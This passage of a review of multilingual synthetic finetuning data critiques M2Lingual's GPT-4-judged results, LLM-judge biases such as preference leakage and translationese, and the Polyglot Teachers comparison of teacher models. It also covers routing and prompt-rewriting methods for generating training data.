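Small models might benefit more from evenly distributed, carefully structured examples. Strangely, though, the smaller Qwen model scored slightly higher than the larger one after training on the same data. Its other results also changed between versions of the paper, with its MGSM accuracy falling from 21.6% in the preprint to 12.2%. That is still above the 8.0% it reached with WildChat, but another experiment would need to confirm the size of the lead.

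### GPT-4 as author, translator and judge

Maheshwary and colleagues also had GPT-4 translate MT-Bench into six languages that they treat as low-resource. These are the scores for M2Lingual and its two closest rivals:

| Language | Mistral: M2Lingual | Mistral: Bactrian-X | Mistral: WildChat | LLaMA: M2Lingual | LLaMA: Bactrian-X | LLaMA: WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 3.92 | 3.58 | 2.23 | 4.73 | 3.13 | 4.52 |
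| Gujarati | 3.30 | 2.75 | 1.22 | 3.91 | 2.75 | 3.60 |
| Hindi | 4.52 | 3.93 | 3.37 | 5.97 | 4.13 | 5.44 |
| Tamil | 2.57 | 2.37 | 1.53 | 4.25 | 2.13 | 4.16 |
| Thai | 4.01 | 4.01 | 3.28 | 5.68 | 3.85 | 5.30 |
| Urdu | 3.80 | 3.21 | 2.34 | 4.50 | 2.63 | 4.27 |

M2Lingual comes first in every language except Thai, where it ties. Its average lead over WildChat is about 1.4 points with Mistral but only 0.3 with LLaMA. LLaMA, the stronger base model, apparently needed less training data in these languages.

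This test is circular, because GPT-4 wrote the training answers, translated the questions and graded the results, and each role could favour M2Lingual. A model trained on GPT-4's Gujarati may more easily understand questions that GPT-4 translated into Gujarati. GPT-4 may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. And if GPT-4 habitually misuses a Gujarati word, a model can learn the mistake from the training data without losing points.

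Researchers have measured the second of these effects in English. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, finetuned copies of Mistral-7B on answers to the same 30,000 prompts by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3. The three teachers then judged the resulting students against one another. For each student, the bias score compares its win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under the two teachers involved:

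bias = (rate from own teacher − average rate) / average rate

If GPT-4o picks its own student 60% of the time and Gemini picks that student 40% of the time, the average is 50% and the bias is 20%. Li and colleagues averaged this bias over both students in each pair and found 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for LLaMA and Gemini, and almost none for GPT-4o and LLaMA.

The bias was strongest for the smallest students and weakest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so they were probably responding to style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the bias between GPT and Gemini fell by about half.

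These findings suggest that some of M2Lingual's leads are more trustworthy than others. The comparison with Aya is doubtful, because people wrote many of Aya's answers and none of them imitate GPT-4. WildChat's answers come from ChatGPT and should benefit from some of the same bias. But Li and colleagues found much less bias when the judge was only related to the teacher model, so WildChat could be slightly ahead despite the tie on MT-Bench. The large gap on Qwen-1.8B is also consistent with the bias being strongest in small models. Bias can't explain M2Lingual's whole advantage, because its better arithmetic scores don't depend on a judge.

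*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested LLM judges on parallel data in several languages and found their verdicts much less consistent in low-resource ones. Neither larger models nor multilingual training improved consistency. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), covers work in which judges agreed fairly well with people when comparing two answers, but less well when scoring one answer at a time, especially in Bengali and Odia. MT-Bench scores one answer at a time, and Bengali is one of the six languages.

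Maheshwary and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on GPT-4's translations and report that these were satisfactory in a limited manual check. A better test would use professional translators, as they did for the other languages, and a judge model from a different company. Speakers of the languages would also read at least some of the answers.

The M2Lingual paper also reports one low-resource test without a judge, in which models translated between ten languages such as Assamese, Somali and Yoruba. M2Lingual again had the best average BLEU score, but it was only 1.02 out of 100 with Mistral and 2.06 with LLaMA. The lead has no practical value because translations this bad are useless.

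### What the rewriting contributed

To measure the effect of each step, Maheshwary and colleagues trained models on the seeds alone, then added the rewritten examples, and then the longer conversations. The preprint also includes a fourth mixture with 60,000 machine-translated parallel examples from the Aya Collection:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Mistral | MT-Bench, LLaMA | MGSM, Mistral (preprint) | MGSM, Mistral (published) | MGSM, LLaMA |
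|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 5.04 | 3.54 | 17.0% | 13.7% | 17.2% |
| With rewritten examples | 5.56 | 6.12 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 28.0% |
| With longer conversations | 6.54 | 6.74 | 15.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| With parallel examples | 5.55 | 5.99 as printed | 16.5% | – | 29.0% |

Rewriting improved LLaMA's arithmetic by almost 11 points. (The published paper's main table has 11.71% for the seeds, but its appendix and the preprint both have 17.18%.) In the preprint, rewriting made Mistral worse at arithmetic, and the full dataset did worse than WildChat, Bactrian-X and OpenAssistant. But in the published version, each step improved Mistral's arithmetic, and M2Lingual came first. The paper doesn't explain the change, so the Mistral results are weak evidence for either conclusion.

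The added examples also make each training set larger, so as a control, Maheshwary and colleagues trained Mistral on about 100,000 unrewritten Aya examples. It scored 4.40 on MT-Bench and 15.3% on MGSM, compared with 5.57 and 18.4% when trained on a similar number of seeds and rewritten examples. However, the preprint lists the same 15.3% for a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Even if the figures are right, the control can't show that the harder requests caused the improvement. GPT-4 also wrote the answers in the rewritten examples, while the answers in the Aya examples came from volunteers or older datasets. GPT-4's answers are probably longer and more detailed, and they resemble what the judge would write. An experimenter could test the two explanations by having GPT-4 answer the original seeds without rewriting them. If a model trained on those answers did almost as well, the benefit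 would come mainly from GPT-4's answers.

An experiment that removed the seeds from the training data fits this explanation. Mistral scored 6.57 on MT-Bench without them and 6.54 with them, so the Aya examples contributed to its chat scores only as starting points for GPT-4. Its arithmetic accuracy, however, fell from 22.0% to 18.0% without the seeds.

M2Lingual may also be larger than it needs to be for chat. When Maheshwary and colleagues finetuned Mistral on only half of the seeds and the examples derived from them, it still scored 6.49 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.79 for a quarter. Arithmetic accuracy kept rising, from 16.1% with a quarter of the seeds to 17.6% with half and 22.0% with all.

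### Whether parallel examples do harm

The last row of the table seems to show that adding parallel translations makes models much worse at conversation. Mistral's average score fell by one point, and its scores dropped in every language.

The average of 5.99 printed for LLaMA in the preprint must be wrong, because the nine scores in that row range from 6.27 to 7.00 and average about 6.65, close to the 6.74 without parallel examples. The published version omits these rows, leaving the figure uncorrected, although its appendix still describes the experiment.

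Two other models in the preprint hardly changed either. Qwen-4B went from 4.23 to 4.24 and Mistral-7B-Instruct from 6.64 to 6.56, so one model out of four was substantially harmed. The preprint reports that parallel examples improved arithmetic by one to two and a half points in three of the four models.

The experiment also can't show whether parallel text is harmful in itself. The added examples were machine translations of existing tasks, many with short answers, and either property could make a model worse at conversation. Dhaliwal and colleagues trained on parallel translations in up to ten languages and generally saw improvement, but they tested arithmetic and API calls rather than chat.

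### What equal numbers per language achieve

M2Lingual's languages are much more evenly represented than those of most other datasets. Each begins with 202 seeds, 100 from the Aya Dataset and 102 from the Aya Collection, and ends with about 2,500 rows on average. The numbers can't be exactly equal, because the Aya Dataset has only 79 examples in Kurdish, one of M2Lingual's languages. This may be one reason the released files have 13,686 seeds instead of 14,140.

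Distributing the data evenly across languages does not seem to hurt performance in English. The WildChat sample had 60,000 English conversations, perhaps 24 times as many as M2Lingual. Yet Mistral scored 7.13 in English with M2Lingual and 7.02 with WildChat, while LLaMA scored 7.17 with M2Lingual and 7.20 with WildChat. A developer can apparently give English a very small share of the finetuning data without losing much English performance, at least when GPT-4 writes the answers.

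But equal numbers of examples did not lead to equal results. LLaMA finetuned on M2Lingual scored 7.17 in English, 6.26 in Japanese and 3.91 in Gujarati. Differences in pretraining probably explain much of this. GPT-4's training answers and its translation of the test may also be worse in Gujarati.

M2Lingual has the same number of examples in each language, but the examples in languages with dozens of contributors probably cover a wider range of subjects. The handwritten seeds in Zulu all come from one volunteer, as do those in Sindhi, and GPT-4 rewrote each of them six times.

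Quality is the biggest unknown, because Maheshwary and colleagues report no ratings by speakers of the 70 languages. Such ratings can reveal problems even in well-resourced languages. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators rate samples from 502,818 examples in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The annotators rated model-generated everyday dialogues positively at least 95% of the time, but generated requests with explicit constraints got positive ratings 80% of the time in French and 72% in Italian. Some answers violated the constraints, and some requests lacked information needed to answer them. M2Lingual relies on similarly complicated requests in languages such as Wolof and Shona, where a model is likely to make more mistakes.

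The choice of GPT-4 also limits who can use the data. M2Lingual has a non-commercial licence, and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to train competitors. When Baiamonte and colleagues looked for datasets a company could safely use, they rejected 45 of 59 candidates, mostly because proprietary models had written some of the content. They replaced such material with text from open Mistral and Qwen models. A developer could do the same with M2Lingual, since its rewriting prompts are public and would work with any model that writes the languages well enough.

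## Which model should write the training data: Polyglot Teachers

A model that writes training data (the teacher) can pass its mistakes on to the model trained on that data (the student), so a teacher with poor Arabic tends to produce students with poor Arabic. Developers often choose the teacher without testing it and usually pick a large, well-known model. For example, Bactrian-X used GPT-3.5 and M2Lingual used GPT-4.

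In *Polyglot Teachers*, published in April 2026, Lester James Miranda, Ivan Vulić and Anna Korhonen compared ten teacher models in six languages, using more than 1.4 million generated examples and 240 student models. The two best teachers had 27 and 32 billion parameters, and both beat much larger models.

### Three ways to use a teacher

Miranda and colleagues started from existing datasets, such as the Aya Dataset and WildChat, and used each teacher in three ways:

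- **Generate:** the teacher reads a few example pairs and writes a new prompt and answer.
- **Translate:** the teacher translates an English prompt and answers the translation.
- **Respond:** the teacher answers an existing prompt in the target language.

In the main experiment, each teacher wrote 3,500 examples with each method in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. Miranda and colleagues repeated this three times and finetuned Olmo 3 7B on each resulting dataset, which produced 180 student models.

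### What the Polyglot Score measures

Half of the Polyglot Score rates the data, using four measures. Two of them are the diversity of the prompts and of the answers, based on the average distance between their vectors. The third is perplexity, which shows how hard the base model finds it to predict an answer:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text. The fourth measure is a rating from 1 to 5 by M-Prometheus 14B, an open LLM judge. Miranda and colleagues convert each measure into standard deviations from its mean and average the four.

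The other half rates the student by how much of the gap between the base model and a reference model it recovers:

recovery = (student − base) / (reference − base)

The reference is a version of Olmo 3 7B that its developers finetuned. If the base model scores 40% on a test and the reference scores 60%, a student that scores 55% has recovered (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75 of the gap. A student at 65% gets 1.25, and one at 35% gets −0.25.

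The result depends heavily on the gap between the reference and the base model. If the reference scored only 42%, the student at 55% would have a recovery of 7.5 and the one at 35% would have −2.5. If the reference did worse than the base model, better students would have lower recoveries. Average recoveries in the study range from −2.48 to 3.10, so some of the gaps were probably small. The paper's tables list the recoveries but not the accuracies used to calculate them.

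Polyglot Teachers averages recovery over an exam with culturally adapted questions, a test in which the student picks the better of two chatbot answers, and the arithmetic test MGSM. None of these tests measures how well the student writes.

### Ten teachers compared

Miranda and colleagues add the two halves together and standardise the result. These are the average scores over all six languages, with three of the languages shown separately:

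| Teacher | Average | Arabic | German | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.726 | 0.145 | 1.655 | 0.214 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.706 | −0.058 | 1.468 | 1.153 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.595 | −0.464 | 1.756 | 0.151 |
| Command A | 0.546 | −1.360 | 1.673 | 1.063 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.469 | −0.488 | 1.644 | −0.105 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.461 | −1.117 | 1.766 | 1.003 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 | 0.312 | −0.072 | 1.000 | −0.079 |
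| IBM Granite Micro | 0.304 | −0.282 | 1.102 | −0.329 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.140 | −0.964 | 1.195 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.356 | −1.693 | 0.891 | 0.322 |

The score is relative, so the best of ten poor teachers would still rank first. A score of zero is supposed to mean an average teacher, but the mean of the ten teachers' average scores is 0.39.

Llama 3.1 70B came ninth, behind a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Across the nine teachers of known size, Miranda and colleagues found no significant relation between size and score (p = 0.507). The teachers' own results on multilingual tests did not predict their scores either (p = 0.529). But nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of size. Larger models scored higher within each of the three families, so a developer who has chosen Gemma should probably still use the 27-billion-parameter version.

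The ranking was fairly stable when Miranda and colleagues used other base models as students, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.87. Gemma 3 27B stayed in the top three for all four base models. Teachers from the student's own family also tended to do well, perhaps because they split text into similar tokens. For example, Qwen3 8B was the best teacher for its own base model. But Llama 3.1 70B came only eighth of 12 for a Llama student, so a shared family doesn't make up for a weak teacher.

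Results for single languages are less trustworthy. In Czech, seven of the ten teachers had the same average student recovery, 0.538, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the data measures. In Arabic, the data measures and student recovery point in opposite directions. The judge rated Command A's Arabic data highest, at 4.00 out of 5, but Command A's students had the lowest recovery. Granite 4.0's data was rated 2.46 and had a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with 5.41 for Command A's, but Granite's students were the only ones with a positive recovery.

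### Predicting a student's results from its data

Training a student for every candidate teacher takes a lot of compute, so Miranda and colleagues asked whether measurements of the data could replace it. They reduced the measurements to a few combined factors and fitted a linear model to predict student recovery from them. On the held-out fifth of the results, the model explained about two thirds of the variation in recovery (R² = 0.664). The factors mainly reflected how fluent and varied the answers were and how long and varied the prompts were. The paper's 93.3% figure is the share of variation in the data measurements that four factors capture, not a measure of how well they predict student recovery.

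The prediction may have been easier than it sounds. The 180 results include three repeats of every combination of teacher and language, so a random split would put near-copies of most test cases in the training set. Every German student also had a higher recovery than every Arabic one, so a model could predict well from differences between languages, which would not help a developer choose a teacher for Arabic. A stricter test would hold back all the data from one teacher.

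A small study of low-resource languages found no such link between data quality and model performance. In *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) had a Qwen model generate examples for classifying news and sentiment in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Five selection methods each chose 64 examples from the same pool, and an LLM judge checked the labels. The method with the most accepted labels (90.4%) produced classifiers with an average score of 0.163 out of 1. Taking the first 64 examples gave 0.167, although the judge accepted only 76.7% of their labels. Within each task and language, the correlation between accepted labels and classifier scores averaged 0.04. But all the classifiers performed poorly and the study used only one random seed, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that data quality is unimportant.

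### The best method depends on the teacher

In a separate experiment, Miranda and colleagues had three teachers write 10,000 examples with one method at a time:

| Language and teacher | Generate | Translate | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, Gemma 3 27B | 0.032 | 0.276 | 0.802 |
| Arabic, Aya Expanse 32B | −0.276 | 0.148 | −1.349 |
| Arabic, Llama 3.1 70B | −0.867 | −1.025 | −0.215 |
| German, Gemma 3 27B | 2.140 | 2.086 | 1.212 |
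| German, Aya Expanse 32B | 1.473 | 1.255 | 1.451 |
| German, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.391 | 0.459 | 1.187 |
| Indonesian, Gemma 3 27B | 1.189 | 1.196 | 0.046 |
| Indonesian, Aya Expanse 32B | 0.039 | 0.733 | 1.606 |
| Indonesian, Llama 3.1 70B | −0.146 | 0.089 | 0.155 |

Polyglot Teachers recommends generating new pairs in high-resource languages, where the seed examples tend to be better, and translating or answering existing prompts in other languages. Generating was the best method for all three teachers in German. In other languages, the choice between translating and answering depends on the teacher. In Arabic, for example, answering existing prompts was the best method for Gemma and by far the worst for Aya Expanse.

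The paper's summary of these gains obscures this difference. It lists "respond", which means answering existing prompts, as the best method for Arabic, with a 355% gain for Aya Expanse over an equal mix of methods. But that figure matches Aya Expanse's score for translating, and answering existing prompts lowered its score from −0.058 to −1.349.

Prompt translation also matters. When Gemma 3 27B translated the English prompts and answered them, its average score over the three languages was 1.36. When a small NLLB model translated the prompts and Gemma answered them, the score fell to 0.80, about the same as when NLLB translated both prompts and answers (0.85). The teacher answers the translated prompt, so clumsy wording can damage the answer too, unlike in MURI, where the answer already exists.

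### Testing the recipe in Tagalog

Miranda and colleagues then applied their advice to Tagalog, which they had not used to develop the score. Gemma 3 27B wrote 10,000 examples, mostly by translating English prompts and answering existing ones, and a Gemma 3 4B base model learned from them. They tested it on FilBench, a benchmark of Filipino language and culture:

| Training data for Gemma 3 4B | FilBench score |
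|---|---|
| 10,000 public Tagalog examples | 47.24 |
| 10,000 examples from GPT-4o mini | 47.67 |
| 10,000 examples from Gemma 3 27B | 49.52 |
| 25,000 examples from Gemma 3 27B | 49.73 |

Changing the teacher from GPT-4o mini to Gemma brought 1.85 points, while two and a half times as much data brought 0.21. The public examples were mostly machine-translated, so the comparison doesn't show how generated data compares with data written by Tagalog speakers. An intermediate step with Aya Expanse as the teacher brought only a slight gain. Miranda and colleagues attribute the larger gain from Gemma to matching the teacher's family with the student's, but Gemma also wrote better Tagalog. One of the researchers, a native speaker, rated 50 examples from each teacher from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them:

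| Teacher | Fluency | Cultural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 2.48 | 3.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.10 | 4.22 |

Aya Expanse came a close second in the six-language ranking but wrote the least fluent Tagalog of the three models. Tagalog isn't one of the 23 languages it officially supports. Reading 50 examples takes an afternoon and was more informative here than the average score.

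### Choosing a teacher for each prompt

A developer can also combine several teachers. Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Arbitrage*, sent each prompt to whichever of several models seemed likely to answer it best. They translated 10,000 English prompts into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian, and used the answers in all seven languages to finetune Aya 23 8B. They compared three ways of choosing the teacher:

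- Fixed routing sends every prompt in a language to a model trained for that group of languages.
- Reward-based routing has nine models answer each prompt and keeps the answer that a reward model scores highest.
- Learned routing trains a small model to predict from the prompt alone which teacher would score highest, so only one teacher has to answer.

GPT-4 compared the resulting students with students that each learned from one of three teachers. The average gain was 56.5% for reward-based routing, 34.7% for fixed routing and 25.6% for learned routing. These percentages appear to compare wins with losses, so 56.5% would mean about 157 wins for every 100 losses. Reward-based routing's gain over the best single teacher, Gemma 2, was 28.1%, although the paper's abstract gives it as 56.5%. Learned routing beat Gemma 2 by only 3.2%, and its student wrote much longer answers than the single-teacher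 students, which may have influenced GPT-4.

The reward model's selections varied by language. It picked Llama 3 for 60% of English prompts and Aya 23 for 53% of Arabic ones. A model built for Chinese supplied 30.7% of the Chinese answers, but one built for Turkish supplied only 0.6% of the Turkish ones. A specialised model is therefore not always the best teacher for its language, at least as measured by the reward model.

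Odumakinde and colleagues also compared two student models trained on Llama 3's output. One was trained on answers that Llama 3 wrote in each language, and the other on translations of its English answers. The first performed 48.9% better, even though English was Llama 3's strongest language.

Routing discards every answer except one. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model merge the best parts of several answers. Salamanca and colleagues later used this method for Tiny Aya.

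### Rewriting prompts before answering them

Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, kept a single teacher and improved the prompts. They collected English prompts from real users and translated about 10,000 into each of 12 European languages, including German, Latvian, Basque and Welsh. Gemma 3 27B rewrote the translations and then answered the results. The first rewrite made the wording more natural. Two others built on that version, one by adapting the content to local culture and the other by making the task harder.

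In one example, an English user asks about food for Thanksgiving. The natural German version uses *Erntedankfest*, the name of the German harvest festival, so the answer lists German dishes instead of American ones. The cultural version asks about Christmas in Germany, a more important holiday there. The harder version asks for a shopping list for the side dishes.

Mora and colleagues finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model on each version, together with other instruction data. Only five of the 12 languages were in its pretraining. The last two columns show how often GPT-4.1 preferred each model's answers to those of the model trained on plain translations:

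| Prompts | Global MMLU | MGSM | Translation (0 to 1) | Difficult chat requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5% | 56.2% | 0.786 | – | – |
| More natural | 53.1% | 56.5% | 0.791 | 57.7% | 63.8% |
| Culturally adapted | 57.9% | 66.0% | 0.805 | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Harder | 54.5% | 65.1% | 0.816 | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| Half cultural, half harder | 57.2% | 67.3% | 0.810 | 67.7% | 66.9% |

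More natural wording made almost no difference on tests with fixed answers but helped with writing, much as Chen and colleagues' comparison of native and translated data would suggest. Changing the content helped much more. The harder prompts led to answers about twice as long, so those student models also had more text to learn from. Extra length can't explain the gains from cultural adaptation, because those answers were slightly shorter than the originals. It isn't clear why local references would improve arithmetic by almost ten points.

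Students sometimes match or beat their teacher on a particular task. In translation, the student trained on harder prompts scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B in German, Spanish, Greek and Welsh, although it was less than a third of the size. It had also learned from other data, so Gemma's weaknesses did not set a strict upper limit on its scores.

Human annotators preferred the mixed model to the one trained on plain translations, but Mora and colleagues could run this check in only two high-resource languages. In Basque and Welsh, models trained on prompts rewritten to sound more natural did worse at arithmetic than those trained on plain translations, while models trained on the other rewrites did better. A rewriting model that is weak in a language may add errors when it rewords the prompts.

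### Judges that prefer translated text

Mora and colleagues concede that LLM judges may have learned from translationese and therefore favour it. They add that translationese may also be easy for a base model to predict if its pretraining data included translations. Most of their test prompts were translations, which may have helped the model trained on plain translations.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, measured this preference in 30 languages. They paired text written by people with a round-trip machine translation of it. GPT-4o compared the two versions in both orders. The bias score is

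bias = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

If GPT-4o makes the same choice in both orders for 160 pairs and picks the machine version in 40 of them, the bias is 25%. The bias was small in high-resource languages and much larger in low-resource ones. GPT-4o tended to choose text that was easier to predict from its English translation.

This problem could affect the Polyglot Score twice, through the judge's rating and through perplexity. Zhang and colleagues note that the training of M-Prometheus, the judge, relied heavily on translated or synthetic data. Nobody has measured how much this changes the ranking of teachers. In the Tagalog ratings, a native speaker also put Gemma first, which is some reassurance.

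### Languages that no teacher knows

The six main languages in *Polyglot Teachers* all have substantial resources. Even Arabic, the least represented of the six, makes up 0.65% of the web collection Common Crawl. Across the six, a language's share of Common Crawl correlated strongly (0.886) with teachers' scores in that language. Six languages are too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern suggests that generated data will be worst in low-resource languages, where developers need it most. For truly low-resource languages, Miranda and colleagues recommend combining generated data with targeted data collection.

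Source texts can help a teacher model that already writes a less-resourced language reasonably well. For *Soro* (2026), a chatbot for Tajik, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 40,000 examples based on Tajik school textbooks, Wikipedia, vocabulary references and other material. The developers checked several hundred by hand, found few defects, and corrected or removed the faulty examples. They credit the authentic sources for this quality, but testing that would require examples that Gemini wrote without them.

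Mora and colleagues did not test languages that existing models barely support, because they consider it obvious that a method based on translation and existing models would fail there. The first examples in such a language have to come from its speakers or their existing writing.
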